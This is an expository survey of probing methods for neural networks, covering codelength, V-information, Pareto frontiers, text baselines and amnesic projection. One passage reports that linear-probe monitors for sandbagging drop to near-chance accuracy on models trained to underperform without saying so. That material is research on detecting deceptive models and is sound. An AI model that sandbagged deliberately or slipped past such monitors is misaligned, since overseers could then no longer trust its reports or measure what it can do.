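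According to *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which probes a time-series model with an online code, a selective probe should compress the real labels but not the control labels. This is true when the control labels are drawn separately for each example, but control labels do compress when each word type is randomly assigned one fixed label. On ELMo's first layer, such labels took about a tenth of the uniform codelength.

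The code length also depends on the order of the data. In Voita and Titov's setup, the first block contains about 40 sentences. If these all come from a few articles on one subject, the first trained probe will do badly on the rest. Shuffling whole sentences, averaging over several orders and reporting the spread reduce this problem. If the activations contain near duplicates, the researcher should keep them in one block. Otherwise the code will be too short, just as a test score is too high when test examples leak into the training set.

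### Information that a limited predictor can use

Another approach is to change the definition of information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with a predictive family V, a set of functions that turn an input into probabilities for the labels. For a linear probe, V contains the functions given by every possible setting of A and b. V must also allow a predictor to ignore its input, so that extra input can never make the best prediction worse.

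H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any member of V can reach when it receives X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest it can reach without an input. The V-information is the difference:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V, the set of allowed predictors, contains every function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with Gaussian noise of fixed variance, usable information equals R² times the variance of the target, in the units that Xu and colleagues use. R² is therefore a measure of usable information.

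The XOR pattern shows how processing can increase V-information. Let V be the linear probes, and let the input be two fair, independent bits. Without the input, the best prediction is 50% for each label, so H_V(Y) is 1 bit. With the two bits as the activation, the two points with label 0 always have the same total score as the two with label 1. Any confidence gained on one pair therefore costs at least as much on the other, and the best linear probe still predicts 50% everywhere. H_V(Y|X) is also 1 bit, and the V-information is zero. (A linear classifier can get three of the four points right, but a confident mistake on the fourth cancels the gain in cross-entropy.)

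If a layer adds the product of the two bits as a third entry, the labels become linearly separable, and a linear probe's cross-entropy approaches zero as its weights grow. The V-information rises to 1 bit because a linear probe can now use the information, but the mutual information stays at 1 bit because the layer adds none. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting an intercepted message, which makes its contents far easier to use without adding to them.

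V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information, which is hard to measure in high dimensions. Xu and colleagues prove that if V is not too flexible, the error of an estimate from N examples typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), neural network probes gave inconclusive results because they predicted a model's future activations with similar error however far ahead those activations were. The study instead compressed the activations into short codes, which made it easier to measure the mutual information between them. The result therefore depends on what information the compression keeps.

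The choice of V can change what is being measured. *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (2025) tracks usable information across the layers of several language models, including Llama models. Its predictions come from the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier activation. This measures how well the existing output layer can use the activation, but a trained linear probe might extract much more from the same layer.

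V-information does not count how many examples a probe needs. In the example with four nouns and four verbs, a linear probe can label the words perfectly on both networks if network B has one entry per word, so both have a V-information of 1 bit. It is also at most H_V(Y), so it reaches a ceiling of its own when a probe becomes nearly perfect. (A conditional version, which measures what a layer adds to a baseline, comes up in the next section.)

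### Accuracy against complexity

*Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argues that a single number does not show the trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its simplicity. The most accurate probe reveals little about the network, because a perfect probe could recover the label from any activation that preserves the information in the input. But preferring the simplest probe favours one-hot vectors, which only identify the word type. A simple probe does well on these vectors because most words have a usual part-of-speech tag, even though the vectors contain no information about how words are related.

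One way to measure how easily a label can be extracted is to train many probes on each representation and plot their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes form a frontier. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, gives each representation a single score.

One of their measures of complexity is the nuclear norm of the probe's weight matrix, which is the sum of its singular values and serves as a continuous proxy for the matrix's rank. Another is the probe's training accuracy on labels shuffled across word tokens, which measures how well it can memorise them.

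In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, probes on one-hot and fastText vectors predicted part of speech more accurately than probes on BERT at every nuclear norm. The setup may explain part of the one-hot result. Pimentel and colleagues trained the one-hot vectors along with the probe and kept all other representations fixed, so some of the learning could have taken place in the vectors, where the probe's nuclear norm does not measure it.

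They conclude that part of speech is too easy a target. Looking up each word's usual tag was already 72% to 87% accurate in their five languages. When they switched to predicting the whole grammatical tree of a sentence, the hypervolume in English was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT's advantage was smaller in Turkish (0.39 to 0.35), and in Marathi fastText was slightly ahead (0.27 to 0.25).

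The frontier makes the choice of complexity measure explicit, but the results still depend on that choice. Pimentel and colleagues make the same point about the variational code, where the prior determines which weights take few bits to encode. With a suitable prior, a researcher could make almost any probe look simple.

### Learning curves

Probes also differ in how their error falls with more training examples. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots held-out loss against the number of training examples and shows that several measures can be computed from this curve. The usual probe score is the loss at one dataset size, and description length is the area under the curve up to that size. The two can therefore rank representations differently, and either ranking can change with more data.

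Whitney and colleagues propose choosing a target loss ε in advance. The ε sample complexity is the number of examples the probe needs to reach that loss. The surplus description length is the area between the curve and ε, which is the total loss above ε on predictions made before the probe reached the target. The table gives their results for part of speech on ELMo, with ε = 0.1. Losses and codelengths are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

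| Measure | Word vectors | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length, 461 examples | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Description length, 474,838 examples | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| Surplus description length | over 40,882 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| Examples needed to reach ε | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

With 461 examples the word vectors have the shortest code, but with the full dataset they have by far the longest. This is because a probe can learn quickly from word identity, while only the contextual layers let it reach a low loss. The surplus measure also separates the two contextual layers more clearly, by a factor of 2.6 instead of 1.2, because it excludes the loss the researcher has decided to accept. However, the researcher has to choose this tolerance, ε, and a different choice could change the comparison.

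Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define information as a function of the data an agent has seen. The agent starts with prior beliefs about how labels relate to activations and updates them on N examples. Bayesian mutual information is the agent's cross-entropy without the activation minus its cross-entropy with it. In their setup, this difference starts at zero. With unlimited data, it approaches ordinary mutual information if the agent's family of beliefs includes the true distribution, and V-information if not.

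Unlike mutual information, this quantity can be negative. Suppose X and Y are independent coin flips, but an agent that has seen no data believes they match with probability 2/3. Without Y, its cross-entropy for X is 1 bit. With Y, it is ½ log₂(3/2) + ½ log₂ 3, or about 1.085 bits, so the quantity is about −0.085 bits.

Something similar happened in their experiments, which used 50 dataset sizes, from a single example to a whole corpus. When labelling grammatical relations in English with very little data, probes overfitted to activations from BERT and two related models, and predicted worse than if they had ignored the activations. The fastText vectors already improved predictions with that little data. For part of speech in English, the performance of random word vectors slowly approached that of fastText vectors as the data grew. Both kinds of vector identify the word type, so they support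 the same predictions given enough data, but those predictions are much easier to learn from fastText.

*Pareto Probing* called for harder tasks. Pimentel and Cotterell, who also worked on that paper, use these curves to withdraw the call, since even part of speech is hard to learn from a few examples. Their reasoning seems right for comparing representations, but it doesn't address the other objection to part of speech, that a probe can do well without using any context.

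### What can still vary at the ceiling

If probes on two layers both reach 99.9% accuracy, with no detectable difference in test accuracy, they may still differ in the ways listed here. But each of these measures can also change for reasons unrelated to how the network organises the information.

| Measure | What can differ at equal accuracy | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Learning curve | Examples needed to reach the ceiling | Choice of examples, type of probe |
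| Description length | Cost of all predictions along the way, or of the weights | Data order and dataset size, or the prior |
| Cross-entropy | Confidence in the correct labels | Strength of the penalty, scale of the activations |
| Margin | Distance from the boundary | Scale of the activations |

Cross-entropy is the easiest measure to report. If one probe gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 and another gives 0.99, both are 100% accurate, but their cross-entropies are 0.152 and 0.0145 bits. When the data are separable, though, doubling the probe's weights lowers the cross-entropy without any change in the network. The comparison is therefore fair only if both probes use the same weight penalty and standardised activations.

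The margin has the opposite weakness. Doubling the weights doesn't change the distance to the boundary, but doubling the activations doubles it. Wilam's margins fell late in training while accuracy stayed at 0.999, so they reflected a change that accuracy did not. The scale of the activations could have contributed to that fall.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, ran into this problem with a related measure. The study used linear probes to distinguish sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from sentences such as "She greeted the woman" over the first 36,000 training steps of OLMo-2, a 1-billion-parameter language model. Average accuracy over the 16 layers reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then hardly changed. Reblitz-Richardson therefore added random noise to the test activations, at five levels from 0.1 to 10, and recorded the level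 at which a probe's accuracy fell below 60%.

For a linear probe, adding noise to the activations is another way of measuring margins. Noise with standard deviation σ in every entry shifts an activation's distance from the boundary by a random amount with the same standard deviation. If all examples are correctly classified at distance m, accuracy falls below 60% when σ exceeds about 4m. Repeating the signal across entries helps only by increasing that distance. For instance, a signal of ±1 repeated in 100 entries puts the examples 10 units from the boundary instead of 1.

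The later layers tolerated 7 to 15 times as much noise as the early ones, and tolerance kept changing after accuracy had levelled off. But typical activations were about eight times as large in the later layers. After Reblitz-Richardson corrected for this, the ratio between late and early layers dropped to about 2, and the change after step 4,000 largely disappeared. Most of the differences that accuracy seemed to have missed were therefore due to the size of the activations.

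Reblitz-Richardson recommends correcting the noise for activation scale when comparing different layers but not when making comparisons within one layer, reasoning that the scale there is fixed. However, training can change the size of a layer's activations, so the scale may differ between checkpoints or fine-tuned models. Correcting within a layer too seems safer.

The study's main evidence that noise tolerance can distinguish models with nearly equal accuracy is a comparison of three models, each fine-tuned on a different set of texts. Each model's best layer had an accuracy of 0.74 or 0.75. The average noise tolerance was 5.63 for the model trained on statements like "Stealing is wrong", and 6.94 and 7.38 for the other two. These are exactly the averages that result if 10, 7 and 6 of the 16 layers fail at a noise level of 3 and the rest last until 10. The whole difference could therefore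 come from three or four layers failing at 3 instead of 10, the next level tested. Testing more noise levels between 1 and 10 would show whether those layers' failure point fell a long way or only from just above 3 to just below it.

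## Baselines from untrained networks, earlier layers and the text alone

To find out how much of a probe's score depends on the network, a researcher needs a baseline. This is a score on the same target from something that lacks the part of the network being tested. Common choices are the same network with random weights, one of its earlier layers, and a classifier that receives only the text. A probe can easily beat one of these baselines and lose to another.

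### Networks with random weights

Zhang and Bowman compared trained recurrent networks with frozen ones that had random weights. They reported in 2018 that probes for part of speech were nearly as accurate on the random networks as on the trained ones, but that the gap widened when the probes had less training data. Garg cites their work as one reason raw accuracy is weak evidence that a network represents a property.

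Memorised words could explain both results. A random network still gives different words different activations, so a probe can learn the tag of each word in its training data. But the probe has no basis for tagging new words on a random network, whereas a trained network tends to place them near words of the same category. As an invented example, suppose a probe tags 97% of familiar words correctly on either network, but 90% of new words on the trained network and 13% on the random one. If 95% of test tokens are familiar, overall accuracy is 96.7% on the trained network and 92.8% on the random one. If a smaller training set lowers the familiar share to 60%, those accuracies become 94.2% and 63.4%. Because the gap can depend this much on training set size, it helps to report an untrained baseline for small training sets as well as large ones. Wilam's probes on Python code, which were tested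 only on new code structures, fit the same pattern and did much worse on the untrained model than on any trained one.

An untrained network can also be too weak a baseline. Li, Cotterell and Sachan trained a linear probe on a randomly reset GPT-2, and it scored far below the accuracy that *Pareto Probing* reports for looking up each word's usual tag. If a probe does better on a trained network than on a random one, training has made the label easier to extract, but the trained network may do no more than keep the word recognisable.

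### What context adds to the word

A stricter baseline keeps the word and removes its context. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel and colleagues do this with a control function c, which works out the word type from an activation R and replaces the activation with a fixed vector for that type. They define the gain as the information about the label T that this replacement destroys:

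G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R)

Since c(R) depends only on R, the data processing inequality guarantees that the gain is never negative. But nobody knows the true entropies, so Pimentel and colleagues estimated each one with the cross-entropy of a trained probe. Cross-entropy includes the KL penalty for imperfect predictions, and therefore

estimated gain = G + (penalty of the probe on c(R)) − (penalty of the probe on R)

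The estimate can be negative if the probe on the full activation is further from perfect than the probe on the fixed vector.

They compared multilingual BERT with fastText this way in the part-of-speech experiments described earlier, keeping the best of 50 probes for each estimate. They also used one-hot embeddings, a second set of vectors in which a word has the same vector in every context. These vectors started as random numbers and were trained along with the probe. The table gives the estimated gain for four of the eleven languages, as a percentage of the label's entropy. A dependency label is the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object.

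| Language | Part of speech, gain over fastText | Part of speech, gain over one-hot | Dependency label, gain over fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.4% | 11.4% | 12.2% |
| Korean | 8.8% | 27.0% | 8.7% |
| Tamil | −3.5% | 31.4% | 1.6% |
| Turkish | −4.2% | 17.1% | 1.2% |

BERT beat fastText on part of speech in five of the eleven languages, by at most 8.8%. On dependency labels, which rely more on context, BERT did better in all eleven, by at most 12.2%.

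In theory, the two part-of-speech columns should be identical, because both kinds of vector identify the word type. But in Tamil, where the probes had only 6,329 training tokens, the estimates differ by 35 percentage points. An estimated gain therefore depends on both the network and how easily a probe can learn from the baseline vectors.

Another approach is to give the probe the baseline and the activation together. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed this in 2021 under the name conditional probing. As Garg describes the method, it involves training one probe on a baseline B, the network's embedding layer, where each word has a fixed vector. Another probe receives B joined to the activation H of a deeper layer. The drop in cross-entropy is the V-information that the deeper layer adds:

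I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y|B) − H_V(Y|B, H)

For example, suppose a text has four equally common kinds of token: "cat" (a noun), "eat" (a verb), "book" as a noun and "book" as a verb. The embedding layer encodes only the word, so a linear probe on it predicts part of speech correctly for 75% of tokens, missing half the occurrences of "book". Suppose the deeper layer is a single number, which is 1 for the noun "book", −1 for the verb "book" and 0 for the other two words. A probe on this layer also gets 75%, because "cat" and "eat" have the same value. A probe on both layers gets every token right, so the deeper layer adds information that comparing the two scores would miss. Its conditional V-information given the embedding layer is half a bit.

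Comparing layers separately penalizes a layer for having discarded part of the word's identity. Hewitt and Liang suspected this kind of bias when they compared the two contextual layers of ELMo. According to Garg, conditional probing on ELMo and RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, showed that deeper layers carry more information beyond the embeddings than the separate comparisons had suggested.

When a probe is conditioned on the embedding layer, a deeper layer could still add information just by copying the previous word, because the embedding of "book" contains nothing about its neighbours. "They" before "book", for example, strongly suggests that "book" is a verb. Testing whether the network does more than copy neighbouring words requires a baseline that includes those words too.

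### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg, an independent researcher and the sole author of the preprint, lets the baseline be any simpler description of the input, provided that the researcher declares it. For a numerical target T and a description O, the floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from O:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T|O)] / Var(T)

Var(T|O) is how much the target still varies among inputs with the same description. The ceiling has the same formula with the full input in place of O. The headroom is the ceiling minus the floor, and the normalised score is

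U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A U of 0 means the probe only matches the simpler description, and a U of 1 means it reaches the ceiling. For categories, Garg uses accuracy instead of R². The probe can score below the floor, which makes U negative, if the activations have lost information that the description contains.

In the "book" example, if O is the word type, the floor is 75% and the ceiling is 100%. The deeper layer alone has a U of (0.75 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0, but a probe that receives both the layer and O has a U of 1. With ideal predictors, adding O to the probe's input cannot lower U, so U computed from the layer alone may understate what the layer adds.

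To find floors for published probes on language models, Garg trained linear and nonlinear models on simple descriptions of the text, using the original probes' training data. The ceiling is usually unknown, because tasks such as predicting a city's location from its name require outside knowledge. Garg set it to 1, which can only lower a positive U. The resulting values are still approximate, because a better text classifier might have reached a higher floor, which would lower U.

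### Two worked cases: Othello and truth

For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg's most detailed description of a square records whether anyone has played there, which player did, and how long ago. This amounts to the board as it would look if no disc were ever flipped. A classifier on this description predicted black, white or empty with 80% accuracy, while a linear probe on Othello-GPT managed 74%:

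U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

So the probe's score is not evidence that the network tracks flips. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe scored 99% against a floor of 81%, for a U of 0.92.

The −0.30 figure compares a linear probe with a nonlinear classifier. When both models are linear, the floor is 0.76 and U is −0.07. Both linear scores are only slightly above the 73% that a model would get in this sample by recognising the empty squares and guessing the colour of the others, as in the original studies. Giving a linear probe both the description and the activation didn't help with the black and white labels either, but with the mine and yours labels it raised accuracy by 18 points over the description alone.

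U also depends on how well the researcher trains the probe. Garg trained a nonlinear probe to classify squares as black, white or empty, using about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues had used. It scored 89%, a U of 0.45. Li and colleagues' nonlinear probe had an error of 1.7% on the same network, which would give a U of about 0.9 against the same floor.

Marks and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models represent whether a statement is true along a linear direction. Garg's text-only baseline for their truth probes uses counts of words, word pairs and short character sequences. It is near chance on most of their datasets, but reaches 97% to 99% on statements that one number is larger or smaller than another. A classifier can do this without representing truth. For statements of the form "x is larger than y", it can give "than ninety" a negative weight and "than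 twenty" a positive one, do the reverse for large and small values of x, and add up the weights.

Transfer to another subject is a better test. After training on the number comparisons, the text classifier was 49% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, and the published probes were 97% accurate:

U = (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94

Words about numbers don't help with translations, so the probes must have used something in the network's activations that is common to both subjects. Truth is the natural candidate, but a text-only baseline can't rule out every other property that true statements share.

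Some transfer tests are less convincing. When Garg trained the text classifier only on "larger than" and tested it on "smaller than", it got every statement wrong, because the same cues went with the opposite label. The published probe on Llama-2-13B got only 7% right, which suggests that it had learned much the same rule about the order of the numbers. The score on Llama-2-70B was 55%. Garg doesn't calculate U in such cases, because a floor far below chance makes it meaningless. Training on both kinds of comparison cancels the cue, just as balanced sentence pairs do, and the probes that reached 97% on translations were trained this way.

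### Places, dates and users

The next table gives Garg's results for two other studies. The probes for places and dates come from Gurnee and Tegmark's study of Llama-2-70B, and the floor uses the spelling of each name. The probes for user attributes come from Chen and colleagues' study of a 13-billion-parameter chat model, and the floor uses the wording of the conversation.

| Target | Metric | Floor | Probe | U |
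|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | R² | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Places in the US | R² | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | R² | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Dates of historical figures | R² | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Dates of entertainment works | R² | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| User's age | Accuracy | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | Accuracy | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |

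The spelling of a place's name predicts its location surprisingly well, partly because some names include a larger region, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". But the probes for the world and the US score far higher than spelling alone, so they are good evidence of geographical knowledge. The probes for New York City are not good evidence, because borough names and numbers in the text predict location about as well. On the smaller Llama-2-7B, the New York probe scored 0.22, below the text-only baseline.

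Equal scores can also mean different things. On Llama-2-7B, the probes for historical figures and for entertainment both had an R² of 0.79, but U was 0.46 for historical figures and 0.75 for entertainment. This may be partly because the entertainment data hold out all of a creator's works together, so a classifier can't learn a creator's style of title from some works and apply it to others.

The user probes have almost no headroom because the wording of the conversations alone predicts the user's attribute with 92% to 98% accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and some of that accuracy comes from the style of the model that wrote them. A text classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations was only 76% to 90% accurate on Llama-2-Chat's. U is unstable when headroom is this small, so one education probe about four points below the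 floor has a U of −1.17.

### When the ceiling falls

A probe's score can also drop because the data have become less informative. Garg shows this with small transformers that combine the results of 32 simulated studies. For each study, the network receives an estimate and its sampling variance σᵢ². The studies also differ from one another with a hidden variance τ², which the network has to infer from how widely the estimates scatter. The probe's target is log Σ 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), which measures the studies' combined precision. The floor uses the sampling variances alone. Because the data are simulated, Garg could calculate the floor and ceiling exactly.

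| Test data | Floor | Ceiling | Probe | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as in training | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Noisier studies | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.82 |

On the noisier studies, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 and the network's prediction error was twelve times as high. Noisier studies contain less information about τ², so no predictor could have scored above 0.47 on them, and the probe recovered about the same share of the achievable R² as on the less noisy ones. Conditional probing has no ceiling for comparison, so it would have wrongly suggested that the representation had deteriorated. With linear probes, the gain from adding activations to the sampling variances fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

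The stable U is a result about this one target. The network's error also rose from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an estimator given τ², and lost information may not account for all of the increase.

The gap between the floor and the ceiling can also disappear because the floor rises. If the sampling variances are much larger than τ², the target hardly depends on τ², and the variances alone predict it almost perfectly. Even a probe with an R² near 1 is then no evidence that the network has inferred anything.

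### Removing cues from format and wording

A researcher who suspects that a probe relies on a particular cue can try to remove that cue. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction is inference to the best explanation). At layer 32 of 40, the probes were 100% accurate in cross-validation. The researchers then removed the part of the activations that could be predicted from the source dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, and accuracy fell to chance.

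Each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so a probe could reach 100% by recognising the benchmark. The abductive questions, for instance, had two answer options and the others had four. This is a serious problem for the original score. But the drop to chance after removing everything that the dataset predicts linearly doesn't show that the model fails to distinguish kinds of reasoning. Because each dataset contains only one kind, the removal leaves the three groups with the same average activation, and the best logistic regression for groups with equal averages has all its weights at zero. Accuracy would therefore fall to chance even if the network had a perfect linear representation of deduction. A real test needs data in which the dataset and the kind of reasoning don't coincide. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* recommends benchmarks where all three kinds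 of reasoning share a format, number of options and vocabulary, and suggests reporting how accurately a probe can identify the source dataset.

Another way is to filter the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes as monitors for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. Filtering out tokens that revealed the behaviour, such as system prompts and written reasoning, lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points across settings. The paper also tests models trained to behave in these ways without mentioning it. On those models, AUROC was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 before filtering.

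An AUROC of 0.51 is practically chance, so anyone relying on the sandbagging probe would have missed a model that sandbagged without saying so. The probe may have failed because the activations contain no linearly decodable sign of sandbagging, or because the obvious cue was enough during training and the probe never learned a subtler one. Only a probe trained without that cue can distinguish these explanations.

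A third option is to make the cue misleading. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) probed four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters for three properties of a request to an AI agent: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing beyond a lookup, and whether it changes anything in the world. Their text baselines were logistic regressions on word counts, on word and character sequences, and on vectors from E5, a pretrained sentence encoder.

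They tested all of these on 920 ordinary queries and 220 whose wording suggests a wrong answer. In one misleading query, a report called "Current Stock" lists 44 cables and the user asks how many it lists. The report's title suggests that someone must check live inventory, but the query already contains the answer. A prediction counts as correct only if all three properties are right.

| Queries | Probes | Text baselines |
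|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.5–94.8% | 83.3–86.0% |
| Misleading | 58.2–62.3% | 35.9–38.6% |

The probes' lead over the best text baseline grew from 7–9 points on the ordinary queries to 20–24 points on the misleading ones, which is good evidence that they use more information than those baselines do. But U, with the best text baseline as the floor and 1 as the ceiling, fell from between 0.47 and 0.63 to between 0.32 and 0.39. The best text baseline was only 14 points below the ceiling on the ordinary queries, so a small lead covered a large share of that gap. The probes also scored at least 30 points lower on the misleading queries. Those queries may be harder in general, but their wording probably misled the probes too.

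The probe's lead also varied by property. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was largest for whether a request changes anything in the world, where the probe scored 97.3% and the best baseline 79.5%. Choo and colleagues define this label by the literal verbs in the request, so it is the property most closely tied to the wording. For whether a request needs outside information, the scores were 72.7% and 64.9%, a difference of only six queries out of 77, so the evidence that the models represent this property is weaker.

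### How strong should a text baseline be?

A text classifier with no limit on its power can match any probe, because the text contains everything the model saw, so comparing the two may seem unfair. For Othello, a short program that replays the moves predicts the board perfectly. If that program were the baseline, no probe could beat it, so no probe score could count as evidence. Yet the existence of such a program doesn't show that Othello-GPT has no representation of the board.

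Garg accepts that the text can contain the same information as the full input. The floor here measures only what a fairly simple classifier can learn from the text with the probe's own training data. The difference between probe and floor is then the network's contribution, whether from knowledge acquired in training or from computation on the input. This reply works if the baseline is simple enough to leave out the computation in question. For Othello, the baseline should include where each player has placed discs but not compute which discs are flipped.

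The researcher also has to declare the baseline before seeing the probe's score, because the choice can determine the result. For the linear black-and-white probe on Othello, U is 0.33 if the baseline uses only the square and the move number. It drops to 0.24 if the baseline also includes information about recent moves, and to −0.30 with the full record of who played where. Garg recommends reporting the whole series when no single baseline is the obvious one. The choice hardly matters in some cases, such as a model fine-tuned on molecules, where four increasingly detailed baselines all gave a U between 0.69 and 0.71 for one of the two electron energies that Garg probed.

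*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) tests whether probes can detect benchmark questions that a model saw in training. The probe has to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions that the model has not seen. It could do so by their wording, so Braun requires two controls. One repeats the whole procedure with random labels. The other is the strongest classifier one can build from surface differences between the two sets, using averaged input vectors, character sequences, simple statistics such as length and punctuation, and the likelihoods that an independent language model assigns to the text. Braun also found that adding features to a baseline doesn't necessarily make it stronger.

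Subtracting the surface classifier's accuracy from the probe's can falsely indicate contamination if the baseline has too many features. In simulations where the model had seen none of the questions, the false positive rate was 3% when the baseline had 96 features, the same number as the activations, and 99% when it had 1,200. With only a few hundred questions, the larger baseline's accuracy fell from 65% to 57% because it estimated the useful direction less precisely. Adding features to make the test stricter can therefore have the opposite effect. Choosing among several baseline classifiers on validation data, as Garg does, reduces this risk.

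Braun avoids the subtraction by testing how accuracy changes across layers. If each layer gets a weight w_l and the weights sum to zero, then

Σ w_l (probe_l − baseline) = Σ w_l probe_l

so the baseline cancels. For example, one can subtract the average accuracy of the early layers from that of the late ones. But surface differences can also be easier to decode at some depths than at others. Braun estimates this effect by splitting the reference questions into two groups that differ in surface features and probing for the difference, which cannot be due to contamination. On real models, this correction introduced more uncertainty than the original test had. One apparently significant result went from p = 0.0075 to p = 0.0745 once Braun took that into account, and none of the audits supported a finding of contamination.

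A network may represent a property even if a probe for it fails to beat a strong text baseline. For example, a chat model might represent its user's age in detail, but if a classifier using only word counts is already 98% accurate, a probe could still score no higher. Settling the question would require conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the user's age, not just a different baseline.

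## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe that beats every baseline shows that a label is linearly decodable. It doesn't show that the network computed the label or that the network's output depends on it. Those two claims are also separate, because a network can compute a label as a by-product and never use it, or use a label that the input already contained in a convenient form.

This distinction matters in transformers because each layer adds to the activation, so anything in the input vector stays there unless a layer cancels it. Suppose one entry of the input vector is 1 for capitalised words and −1 for the rest, every layer adds 0 to that entry, and no later weight uses it. A linear probe for capitalisation then scores 100% at every depth, even though the network has computed nothing about capitalisation and setting the entry to 0 would leave every output unchanged. High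 accuracy on a label that can be read from the input is therefore weak evidence that the network computes or uses that label. *Before the Choice* (2026) makes a similar point about deterministic models, for which the question is how the network organises and uses information already in the input.

Comparing a probe's accuracy with that of probes on earlier layers and text baselines can provide evidence that the network computes the information the probe reads. Researchers have to change the network's training task or its activations to find out whether the network uses that information.

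### Training a network that has no use for the label

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, changed the task so that tense couldn't help a model choose an answer. They used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where a model has to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied. This left 69,652 of the 392,702 training pairs. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of model on an equally large sample of the full dataset.

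They then froze the models and trained probes (small nonlinear neural networks) to predict tense. For one type of recurrent network, the probe scored 82.8% on the past-tense model and 82.9% on the comparison model, where guessing would give 50%. Similar experiments gave 78.8% and 79.5% for whether the subject was singular or plural, and 75.5% and 76.1% for the object.

Much of this information came from GloVe, the pretrained word vectors the models started with. When models trained on the full dataset started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. But some information remained even when the model had no pretrained vectors and its task did not require tense. The past-tense model with random starting vectors still scored 63.1%.

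In a synthetic version, the task was to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. Ravichander and colleagues inserted a *c* into a random half of the strings, and probes detected the *c* well above chance. Probe accuracy was lower for networks with smaller activations, which suggests that networks with spare capacity tend to keep irrelevant information.

These results are strong evidence that a probe can succeed on a label the network doesn't need. They don't show that the comparison models didn't use tense, since two networks can have equal probe scores but use the information differently. Testing whether the models used tense requires intervening on the models themselves.

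### Removing a label by projection

If a probe has weights w, let ŵ be w divided by its length. Projection removes the part of an activation h that lies along ŵ:

h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

The noun and verb probe from the first section has w = (2, −2), so ŵ = (1, −1)/√2. Projection moves both the noun at (2, 1) and the verb at (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5), so the probe now gives both the same output. If a probe's weight matrix W has several linearly independent rows, the projection is P = I − Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹W, so WPh = 0 for every activation h.

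After one probe's directions are removed, a new probe can often find the label along another direction. *Null It Out* (2020) therefore introduced iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, projects out its directions, trains another on what remains, and repeats. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used this method to test what BERT needs to predict words. They removed a property from the last layer until probe accuracy was within one percentage point of the accuracy from always guessing the most common label, then measured how accurately BERT predicted the word at each position. The input included the word itself in this version, so BERT's accuracy before removal was about 94%. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

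| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
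| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes predicted phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but removing the boundary information did not reduce BERT's accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word from BERT, removal reduced its accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points. They also found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal, but this is weak evidence by itself because it comes from six properties with very different guessing baselines.

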